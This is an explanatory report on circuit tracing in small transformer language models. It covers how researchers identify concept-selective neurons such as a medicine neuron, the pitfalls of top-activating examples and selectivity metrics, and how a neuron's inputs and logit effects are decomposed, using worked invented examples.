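# Tracing the circuits behind concept neurons in small language models

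## What are neurons, heads and circuits in a small transformer?

Circuit tracing explains a neural network's output by finding which internal parts produced it and how those parts affected one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer trained networks. The networks in this report are language models, which take a stretch of text and give a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model, called weights, until its predictions are good. Nobody writes the rules the model follows, and the weights have no labels explaining what they do.

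Researchers have found that some neurons, which are single units in these models, are strongly active on text about one subject, such as medicine, and nearly inactive on other text. A circuit is an account of how earlier parts of the network produce such a neuron's value and whether later parts use it.

### From token to prediction

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has the plain design that most researchers in this area assume. It stores an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. When the model processes the text "The nurse checked the patient's blood", it looks up the embedding for the last token, "blood", and adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every token in the text has its own stream.

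The stream then passes through 12 layers, each with two stages: a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, and each head also has access to the streams of earlier tokens. Both stages only add. The stream at any depth is therefore exactly the embedding plus the outputs of all the parts so far, which is why it makes sense to ask how much any one part put in. Researchers say that a part "reads" from the stream when it computes something from the vector there, and "writes" when it adds a vector back.

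Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At "blood", a head scores that position and each one before it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions. A head might carry information from "patient" to "blood", but it can never carry information from a later token to an earlier one. The MLP works on each position separately.

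After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. If the layers have processed the text correctly, the logit for "pressure" is high.

### A single neuron

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small consists of 3,072 neurons working side by side. In the notation of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, simplified here to one neuron, the calculation is

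$$a = \text{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot \gamma(x) + b), \qquad \text{output} = a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

The function $\gamma$ normalises the stream vector $x$. The dot product with the read vector $w_{\text{in}}$ is large when the stream points in a similar direction, and the bias $b$ sets how large it has to be before the neuron responds. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. Its output, $a$, is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its write vector $w_{\text{out}}$, scaled by $a$, to the stream. A neuron in GPT-2 small therefore has 1,537 parameters: 768 in the read vector, 768 in the write vector and one bias.

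A neuron's read and write vectors need not resemble each other. A neuron that responds to medical text could write a vector that raises the logits of drug names, one that only a later head reads, or one that has no noticeable effect. Its activations alone are not enough to determine which of these it does.

Newer models mostly use gated MLPs. According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), the Llama and OLMo models use a version called SwiGLU and Gemma uses a close relative, GeGLU. A gated neuron has two read vectors, and its activation is a product:

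$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a curve much like GELU. The second factor can have either sign, so a gated neuron can push the stream strongly along its write vector or strongly against it. Earlier parts of the model can affect the neuron through either read vector. Both facts make "the neuron is active" vaguer than it is for GPT-2.

The Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI built for this kind of study, keep the ungated neuron. But as Dunefsky and colleagues note, their attention and MLP run in parallel, both reading $x_{\text{pre}}$, so a head cannot influence a neuron in its own layer. Gurnee and colleagues point out that first-layer neurons therefore depend only on the current token.

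### Circuits, nodes and edges

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation on some task. The nodes are individual units such as neurons, and the edges are causal influences between them. "Sparse" means the circuit contains a tiny fraction of the available units.

In such a graph, the parts upstream of a neuron are those that affect its activation. They are the embeddings, the heads and neurons in earlier layers and, in GPT-2, the heads in the same layer. These parts can be at the same position as the neuron or, through attention, at earlier positions. The parts downstream of the neuron are those its output affects, ending with the logits.

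Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, because its edges can differ between positions. Suppose a medicine neuron is active on both "nurse" and "blood" in the example sentence. Its weights are the same at both positions, but on "nurse" the word's embedding may be enough to activate it, while on "blood", which has many non-medical uses, it may depend on a head that carries information from "patient". The two nodes would then have different upstream edges, and probably different downstream ones. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which studies how Pythia models choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The model has to register the plural at "keys" and use it at "cabinet", so they analyse the neurons at each position separately.

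Other researchers define the graph differently. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, remove a node at all token positions at once. Their nodes are also finer, since each read from or write to a single coordinate of the residual stream counts as a node. An edge is a nonzero weight, so a single neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to one is already a circuit of three nodes and two edges. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses only MLP neurons as candidate nodes in its comparison on GPT-2 small, leaving out heads and stream coordinates. A circuit of 50 nodes in one paper may therefore be larger or smaller than a circuit of 50 nodes in another, depending on how each paper defines a node.

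### Which models count as small

A small model here has up to about a billion parameters and, in practice, few enough neurons that a computer can score each one on every example.

| Model | Layers | Stream width | Heads per layer | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
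| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 8 | 2,048 | 128 | 8,192 | 65,536 |

For the last row, Gao and colleagues give eight layers and a width of 2,048 for most of their experiments, but the head and neuron counts come from *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), whose 415.7-million-parameter model follows their method and has the same depth and width. OpenAI's model card, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, lists 0.4 billion parameters, which is consistent with that size. Unlike the other models, this one was trained with most of its weights forced to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

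Researchers work at this scale partly because small models need less compute. *Circuit Claims* uses a model sized to learn the task while keeping repeated extraction, ablation (replacing a part's activation with an uninformative value) and comparison across training runs practical. Individual neurons also matter more in a small model. When Gurnee and colleagues set one French-text neuron to zero in Pythia-70M, the model's prediction error on French rose by 8% on average. Doing the same to one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, which has about 524,000 neurons, raised the error by 0.2%.

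Openness also matters. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every model in the family on public data in the same order and released 154 training snapshots of each. They also gave each model separate embedding and unembedding matrices, because earlier work suggested this makes interpretation easier. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. Yao and colleagues used the snapshots to follow a circuit as it formed in Pythia-1B and in ten separately trained copies of Pythia-410M.

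The drawback is that small models know less. Gurnee and colleagues found that factual properties and some contextual ones get their own neuron only in large enough models. OpenAI's sparse model is also of limited use to anyone interested in medicine because it was trained on Python code. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its sparse models are much smaller than frontier systems and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

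### Why one neuron can stand for several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes tracing harder. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more features to represent than neurons spreads each feature over several neurons, so that features share neurons.

The words "social security" are separate tokens, but together they mean something that neither means alone, so a model does better if it can detect the pair. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that were active on the phrase and mostly inactive when only one of the words was present. Each neuron was also active on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, so none of them could identify "social security" on its own. But the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

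In an idealised case, three neurons each have activation 1 on "social security" and on a separate list of other phrases, with no overlap between the lists. Their activations then sum to 3 on "social security" and at most 1 on anything else, so a later neuron with a threshold of 2 can detect the phrase. A layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 4.8 billion triples. Triples that share neurons interfere with one another, so the usable number is far lower, but it can still be much larger than 3,072.

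The trick suits two-word phrases because only one can end at a given token, so the model never has to represent two of them in the same place. A subject such as medicine, by contrast, persists over a whole passage and coexists with other properties of the text. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that a model would benefit from dedicating a whole neuron to such a subject to avoid interference. They found neurons that appear to be dedicated to context, mostly in middle layers, but they stress how hard it is to prove that a neuron responds to nothing else.

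### Why the hidden activations and not the outputs

Researchers can look for meaningful units in the 3,072 activations inside an MLP layer or in the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Only the activations form a privileged basis, which is a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out.

If we rotate every vector in the residual stream by the same matrix $R$, and rotate all the read and write vectors to match, each neuron has the same activation as before, because $(R\,w_{\text{in}}) \cdot (R\,x) = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$, and the model makes the same predictions (apart from small effects of the normalisation step). But every coordinate of the stream has changed, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of an MLP output, such as coordinate 412, to mean anything.

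The same kind of rotation changes the result inside the layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose there are two neurons and, for simplicity, the nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero. Inputs of (1, −1) become (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The individual neurons are therefore part of what the layer computes, which makes it more likely, though far from certain, that each one means something by itself.

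Arora and colleagues say this is probably why the circuits they measured in Llama 3.1 8B on a grammar task were about a hundred times smaller when made of MLP activations than when made of MLP output coordinates.

Trained models do not follow the theory exactly. If the stream's coordinates were arbitrary, large values should be spread across all of them. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model in which 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates had extreme values at a typical layer. These outliers remained when they changed the normalisation step so that it no longer favoured any coordinate. They then trained models with a random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models performed equally well without extreme coordinates in the stream, which shows that transformers do not need them.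 The researchers tentatively suspect that the outliers come from Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the existing coordinates as special.

OpenAI's sparse model is a different kind of exception. Rotating its residual stream would replace the zeros in its weight matrices with other numbers, so the choice of output coordinates is not arbitrary in this model. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), which studies the model, accordingly uses "neuron" for one of the 2,048 coordinates of an MLP layer's output. These neurons are not the hidden units described above, so counts of the two are not comparable.

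### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Because of superposition, many researchers study units learned in a second, smaller training process instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce a model's activation vectors while keeping most of its own hidden units at zero. Each hidden unit is a learned feature that corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, typically one that combines many neurons.

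A transcoder is built similarly, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Dunefsky and colleagues train it to minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total activation of its features. It can then replace the layer in a circuit. Each of its features has the same structure as an ungated neuron, with an encoder vector that reads from the input, a nonlinearity, and a decoder vector that writes to the output.

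Both tools only approximate the original model and leave some error behind, and Arora and colleagues dispute that circuits need them at all.

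## How do researchers show that a neuron responds to a concept such as medicine?

Researchers can look for a medicine neuron by concept search or neuron search, two methods that Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) distinguish in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*. Concept search starts with a neuron and looks for what its most activating texts have in common. Neuron search starts with texts labelled for a concept and looks for neurons whose activations match the labels. Either method can find a concept-selective neuron, which fires (has an activation above a threshold the researcher picks) much more on text about the concept than on other text. Neither method can show that the model uses the neuron, so researchers need an ablation experiment to test that.

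### Reading the strongest-activating texts

The simplest method is to run a large corpus through the model, sort the passages by the neuron's activation and read the highest-ranked ones. Even if the top twety passages are all about drug trials, the neuron may still not be a medicine neuron, because twenty passages out of millions are a tiny and unusual sample of what makes it fire.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the top examples were misleading for a neuron in the second layer of Pythia-70M. Across 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" inside German words beginning "Schönhe". The neuron also fired on many different unrelated phrases, including "prime factors", which no one could have guessed from the top 20.

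The choice of corpus can also create a pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four corpora.

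The annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the coordinates. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Their "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final layer, not hidden MLP units, so the percentages may not apply to neurons in GPT-2 or Pythia. Their advice to use several corpora still applies, because in a corpus of medical abstracts the top passages will be medical for every neuron.

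### Comparing labelled texts

When researchers search for a neuron that responds to medicine, the text labelled "not medical" matters as much as the medical text. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and of other people, the search cannot distinguish that neuron from one that responds to anything political. If the other people's names are replaced with random tokens, a neuron that responds to people in general will also fit the labels.

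One label that researchers created themselves was whether a passage came from PubMed abstracts or from one of eight other sources, such as GitHub, Wikipedia and the Enron emails. A neuron that distinguishes the PubMed passages from the rest could be responding to medicine, biology or the writing style of abstracts.

Whether a neuron appears specific to one language can depend on which other languages researchers test. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 57.6% of the Chinese language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B belong to a group that Chinese shares with Japanese. A researcher who compared Chinese only with European languages would probably have labeled all of them as specific to Chinese.

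The results also depend on how neurons are ranked. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looks at neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 models. With a ranking based on gradients and activations, removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons reliably hurt English more than Chinese in only five. With a ranking based on activation size, each effect held in seven of nine models.

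Some measures don't need a firing threshold. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by a neuron's value at the final token and computes average precision, which is high when sentences about the concept come first. Arora and colleagues use AUROC (also called AUC), the probability that a random example of the concept activates the neuron more than a random example of something else. Several neurons in their table score a perfect 1.000 for Arabic.

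### Why a selective neuron can fire mostly on other text

A high AUC does not mean that most of a neuron's firings are about the concept. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of medical tokens and 1% of other tokens, and that 2% of the corpus is medical. In 100,000 tokens, it fires on 1,800 of the 2,000 medical tokens and 980 of the 98,000 others. The share of its firings that are medical is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.98} \approx 0.65$$

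Only about two thirds of the neuron's firings are on medical tokens, even though it is 90 times as likely to fire on a medical token as on any other. That share would fall to 15% if only 0.2% of the corpus were medical. It would be 99% on a test set with equal numbers of medical and other tokens, the kind many researchers would build.

Gurnee and colleagues found a real case of this when they looked for neurons that respond to the titles of scientific papers. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 on their test set. F1 combines precision, the share of the neuron's firings that are on the concept, with recall, the share of the concept's tokens on which it fires. But paper titles accounted for less than half of all the neuron's activations, and the rest were on section titles.

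In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. They reasoned that a good measure should give a lower score when the description is too narrow or too broad. To imitate a description that is too narrow, they removed half of the concept's labels at random. The table shows this test on the invented medicine neuron, with activation counted as 1 when the neuron fires and 0 otherwise.

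| Measure | All medical tokens labelled | Half the labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.945 | 0.941 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

AUC and the difference in means hardly change, because the 1,000 tokens that lost their labels are few compared with the 98,000 other tokens. Precision does drop, but it doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad. If the description were "science" instead of "medicine", precision could only rise, since every firing on a medical token would still count as correct and some of the other firings would too. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. They also swap the meanings that Gurnee and colleagues give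 to "precision" and "recall", because they treat the description as predicting the neuron, while Gurnee and colleagues treat the neuron as predicting the label.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues introduced two ways of training sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons. They first keep the neurons whose mean activation differs most between text with and without the label, then search for the best set of *k* neurons and test the probe on new text. With *k* = 1, the probe uses the single neuron that best predicts the label. They did this for more than 100 labels in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

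The labels included the phrases "blood pressure", "side effects" and "clinical trials". For each phrase, the researchers used 2,000 short texts that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that ended with its second word preceded by something else. A neuron that responds to every use of "blood" or every use of "pressure" would do badly on this test. Many neurons did almost perfectly, but they also fired on unrelated phrases that the dataset did not contain, as the "social security" neurons did.

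Researchers can use a neuron's precision and recall to decide what to check next. A neuron with high precision and low recall for medicine might respond only to cardiology, and one with low precision and high recall might respond to science in general, or to several unrelated things. Researchers can also average the neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes and found that most responded to a sport in general, while the "ice hockey" neuron looked more like a Canada neuron.

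When a concept applied to a whole passage, the researchers averaged each neuron's activations over the passage. The average does not show which tokens the neuron fired on. For example, a neuron that fires only on French nouns will have a high average on French text, and so can look like a neuron that responds to French in general. The researchers therefore also recorded the activation on every token, and found that one neuron in Pythia-1B fired on the word "return" only in Go code.

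If a probe predicts medicine poorly from one neuron but well from ten, the model might be using superposition, or it might have separate neurons for drugs, symptoms and surgery. A probe can also leave out a useful neuron because another one carries the same information. And a neuron can predict a label well without having much effect on the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated single neurons that predicted people's gender or occupation, the model's answers changed very little.

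### Concept-driven attribution

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, choose neurons by their effect on certain words. Working with GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters, they ran 2,000 sentences about a concept through the model and averaged the final-layer vectors over every token and sentence. They fed this "concept vector" back in as though it were the embedding of a single token. Then they set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the change in the log-probabilities of a hand-picked list of words $T$:

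$$E_j = \sum_{t \in T} \left| \log p_{\text{without } j}(t) - \log p(t) \right|$$

Researchers compute the probabilities from the output of the neuron's own layer and skip the later layers. The neurons with the highest scores are the "concept neurons". This method is faster because it tests each neuron once instead of once per sentence.

Researchers applied the method to hate speech and gender. For medicine, the word list might include "patient", "diagnosis" and "dose". A neuron that changes the probability of nearly every noun would get a high score even if it fired on all kinds of text, so a high score does not show that a neuron is selective for the concept. The averaged vector is also unlike any input the model received in training.

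For gender, Kavuri and colleagues subtracted each neuron's effect on words for the other gender as a control. After they switched off the top 11 "male" neurons, the model's accuracy in identifying men's gender from their biographies fell from 98% to 5%, while its accuracy for women rose from 95% to 99%.

The hate-speech result is less convincing. The researchers switched off ten neurons and tested the model on ten of the sentences they had used to build the concept vector. The model gave the correct last token an average probability of about 5 in a million, compared with 20 in a million for a uniform guess over the vocabulary. A model that does worse than guessing may have lost the ability to predict any text, and the main results include no neutral sentences that would rule this out.

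### Automatic descriptions

Even GPT-2 small has too many neurons to interpret by hand. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), Bills and colleagues proposed in 2023 using a language model to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. The labeling model usually gets only the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, so it can make the same mistakes as a person who reads only those texts.

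Bills and colleagues checked a neuron's description by asking a model to predict the neuron's activations from the description, then correlating the predictions with the real values. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation passes on an ordinary sample of text but fails on one that combines top-activating texts with random ones, as Bills and colleagues' sample did. Such a sample might contain many medical passages and some recipes and football reports, but hardly any biology, so the descriptions "medicine" and "life science" would get similar scores.

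*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a similar weakness. A language model writes 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not, but it is told to make the second group completely unrelated to the description. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) uses a harder test for sparse-autoencoder features from a model trained on medical text. One language model describes a feature from its top documents, and another estimates whether the feature is active on a given text. The second model is told to look for the specific concept and not just the same broad subject. The description "medicine" would be useless on a medical corpus because it would fit nearly every text.

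Other methods are meant to make the description richer. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the description into several independent conditions, which suits polysemantic neurons. *ADAG* (2026) describes the text that activates a neuron separately from the continuations its output makes more likely.

### Separating a concept from its words

A neuron that fires on medical text may only be detecting words like "patient" and "surgery". To check whether it responds to the concept of medicine, researchers need text that uses such words in other contexts, as well as medical text that doesn't use them.

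Code is convenient for testing this because a program can check whether a snippet contains a loop or only the word "for". In *CSP-Atlas*, a 2026 preprint, Piotr Wilam studied 106 Python concepts in OpenAI's sparse code model. Of these, 43 were syntactic constructs, such as loops and imports, and 63 were builtins, such as `print` and `list`. He generated 63,800 prompts that each combined a construct with a builtin, and recorded the model's MLP outputs at the last token. For each construct, he kept the units that were active whichever builtin appeared with it, and he did the same for each builtin across constructs.

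He then wrote control prompts for the 58 concepts that have a distinctive keyword. These prompts use the keyword without the concept, by putting it in a string, a comment, a variable name, a dictionary key or a printed message. For the `break` statement, one control is `breakdown_count = 5`. A unit counts as "concept-only" if it is active for the real construct but not for the controls.

At a low activation threshold, concept-only units made up an average of 8.3% of the units for syntax and 2.4% of those for builtins, so most units that responded to a construct also responded to its bare keyword. The concept-only share was highest for six one-line statements such as `break` and `import`, at about 30% in the sixth of the eight layers.

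The 62.5% in the preprint's abstract comes from the same layer at a much higher threshold. Only 16 units remained at that threshold for the six statements together, and ten of them were concept-only. The count was 32 of 55 for 18 other constructs and 0 of 36 for builtins. Wilam points out that his method makes the zero for builtins more likely, because keeping only what `print` has in common across 43 constructs removes most of what it does in any one of them.

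These results are suggestive at best. Wilam ran no ablations, so the concept-only units may have no effect on the model's output. These units are also MLP output dimensions, not hidden units. His example controls are single lines, while many of the main prompts place code inside functions or classes, so some concept-only units could be responding to that difference.

Medicine has no equivalent of a Python parser, but a researcher could build similar controls by hand:

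| Text | Medical words? | About medicine? |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon closed the incision and checked for bleeding. | Yes | Yes |
| The striker placed the ball with surgical precision. | Yes | No |
| It hurts when he breathes in, and he was up all night coughing. | Few | Yes |
| The nurse in the novel hid the letter from the detective. | Yes | No |
| The council approved the new car park. | No | No |

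A neuron's activation should follow the last column if it tracks the subject and the middle column if it tracks vocabulary. The texts would need to be similar in length and style, so that those differences couldn't explain the neuron's response. The researcher would also have to decide in advance how to label hard cases, such as a novel with a realistic surgery scene.

Word order also matters. When the model processes "surgical", it has not yet reached "precision", so "striker" must come before "surgical" for the model to have a chance of recognising the figurative use. A first-layer neuron in Pythia cannot pass this test because its input depends only on the current token.

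### One neuron, several activation ranges

The size of a neuron's activation may carry information, as well as whether the neuron fires. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied hidden-state coordinates, rather than MLP neurons, in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B. For each topic or other label, they selected the 30% of coordinates with the highest activations. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the coordinates selected for positive film reviews were also selected for negative ones, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

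They then plotted each unit's activations separately for each topic. The values for one topic usually formed a bell curve, and in the most strongly activated units the curves for different topics had different centres. In one Llama unit, stories about microchips produced activations typical of technology news. Technology stories near the top of the unit's range also involved business matters such as subscription plans, and those near the bottom mentioned subjects such as marathons and soldiers. A list of top-activating texts would have misrepresented this unit.

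Haider and colleagues tested this idea by setting units to zero only when their activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for the target topic. They compared this with always setting the same units to zero. For GPT-2 on news articles, both methods cut accuracy on the target topic by more than 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 6 points with the range method and by 16 points when the units were always set to zero. In Llama, it fell much further, by 48 and 66 points respectively.

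The ranges therefore overlap substantially. A range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average covers about 99% of a bell curve. If two topics have equally wide curves with centres two standard deviations apart, 69% of one topic's activations will fall inside the other's range. A medicine neuron could likewise activate moderately on biology and more strongly on medicine, with plenty of overlap. Whether it counted as selective would then depend on the researcher's threshold.

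## What feeds a concept neuron, and what does the neuron feed?

Because the residual stream is a sum, a neuron's input is also a sum, with one term for every earlier part of the model. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each head, each earlier neuron and the current word contributed to the activation of, for example, a medical-text neuron on a particular sentence. They can run the same arithmetic forwards to find which logits and later parts of the model the neuron affects.

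The example here is an invented medicine neuron in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small. The model has just processed "The doctor examined the injured", and the neuron is active on "injured". *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) shows a real medicine neuron, which is active in medical text such as PubMed abstracts and has close counterparts in GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights.

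### Splitting the neuron's input

Before GELU, the neuron has an input $z = w_{\text{in}} \cdot \gamma(x) + b$, which researchers call its pre-activation. The normalisation step $\gamma$ subtracts the mean of the stream vector's coordinates, divides by a scale $\sigma$ (roughly their standard deviation), and then multiplies and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Only the division makes the step nonlinear, because $\sigma$ depends on the stream. Everything else can go into an adjusted read vector $w$ and an adjusted bias $b$. With $\sigma$ fixed at the value it took on this sentence,

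$$z = b + \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(w \cdot e + \sum_{h} w \cdot o_h + \sum_{m} w \cdot o_m\Big)$$

where $e$ is the embedding (token plus position), $o_h$ is the output of a head and $o_m$ is the output of an earlier MLP layer, all at "injured". This is an equality and not an estimate, so the terms add up to exactly the input the neuron received.

| Part | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
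| Bias | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Embedding of "injured" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Head A | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Neuron J, in an earlier layer | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Everything else | −0.2 | 2.4 |

GELU turns the input of 2.4 into an activation of about 2.38. Without head A, the input would be 0.9 and the activation about 0.73. The word "injured" is therefore enough to activate the neuron weakly, as it might in a football report, and head A accounts for most of the remaining activation.

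The contributions add up before GELU but not after it. Removing only head A lowers the activation by 1.65, and removing only the embedding lowers it by 0.98. These drops sum to 2.63, which is more than the whole activation. Removing both makes the input 0, so the activation falls only to 0.

The activation of 0.73 is also correct only if removing head A changes nothing else. But removing it would change the residual stream, and therefore $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ fell by 5%, the remaining contributions would grow slightly and the activation would be 0.82. Head A might also feed neuron J. If half of J's 0.8 depended on head A, the activation would be about 0.35 with $\sigma$ unchanged. The 1.5 in the table is head A's direct contribution, which passes through the residual stream alone. Its total effect would also include any effect through J.

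"Everything else" can include large contributions that cancel. A neuron in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small has 84 heads and 18,432 neurons upstream, so a remainder of −0.2 could be the sum of +5.0 and −5.2. Some of this cancellation may be useful to the model. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by reading what an earlier part wrote and writing its negative. Such a neuron would have read and write vectors that point in nearly opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in almost all the neurons that fire very often, most of which are in the first quarter of the network. If one part writes something and another erases it, both get large entries in the table even though they have no combined effect.

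A gated neuron needs two of these tables, one for each read vector. Its activation depends on the product of two sums, so the effect of a head's contribution to one sum depends on the size of the other.

### Splitting a head by word and a layer by neuron

Knowing that head A contributed 1.5 is not very informative without knowing which words the information came from. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, Dunefsky and colleagues can split its contribution by source token:

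$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\, w \cdot o_h = \sum_{s} A_{s} \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma}\, w \cdot (W_{OV}\, \hat{x}_s)$$

Here $A_s$ is the attention weight that the head gives to token $s$, $\hat{x}_s$ is the normalised stream at that token, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's value-output matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. For head A, the split might be:

| Source token | Attention weight | Contribution per unit of attention | Share |
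|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "doctor" | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| "examined" | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| The other three tokens | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The start marker is a special token that researchers often put before the text. Attention weights must sum to one, so heads frequently attend to this marker when they have no information to move. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in one version of GPT-2 medium, the median head takes a vector from the marker that is 19.4 times shorter than the average vector it takes from other tokens. A high attention weight is therefore not evidence that a token contributed anything.

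The split treats the attention weights as given, so it shows that 1.20 came from "doctor" but not why head A attended to "doctor". Dunefsky and colleagues accept this limitation, which is standard in the field, because an earlier part can affect the attention weights in very nonlinear ways. A part whose only role was to direct head A to "doctor" would get no credit in either table, even if the neuron would have been almost inactive without it.

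An MLP layer is easier to split. Its output is a constant plus each neuron's activation times its write vector, so the contribution of neuron J is

$$a_J \cdot \frac{w \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{J}}{\sigma} = 2.0 \times 0.4 = 0.8$$

The first factor is J's activation on this sentence. The second depends only on the model's weights, apart from the scale. Dunefsky and colleagues derived the same formula for transcoder features, but it is exact for neurons.

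### What the neuron changes downstream

The medicine neuron adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream at "injured", and every later layer, as well as the unembedding matrix, can read it there. Direct logit attribution measures the last of these routes. If $u_v$ is the unembedding vector of token $v$, adjusted for the final normalisation step, and $\sigma_f$ is that step's scale, the neuron directly adds

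$$a \cdot \frac{w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_v}{\sigma_f}$$

to the logit of $v$. Suppose the second factor is 0.5 for "patient" and −0.1 for "car".

| | With head A | Without head A |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2.38 | 0.73 |
| Added to the logit of "patient" | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| Added to the logit of "car" | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Difference | 1.43 | 0.44 |

Adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the difference matters. A difference of 1.43 multiplies the odds of "patient" over "car" by about 4.2. Without head A, the neuron would multiply them by only 1.6.

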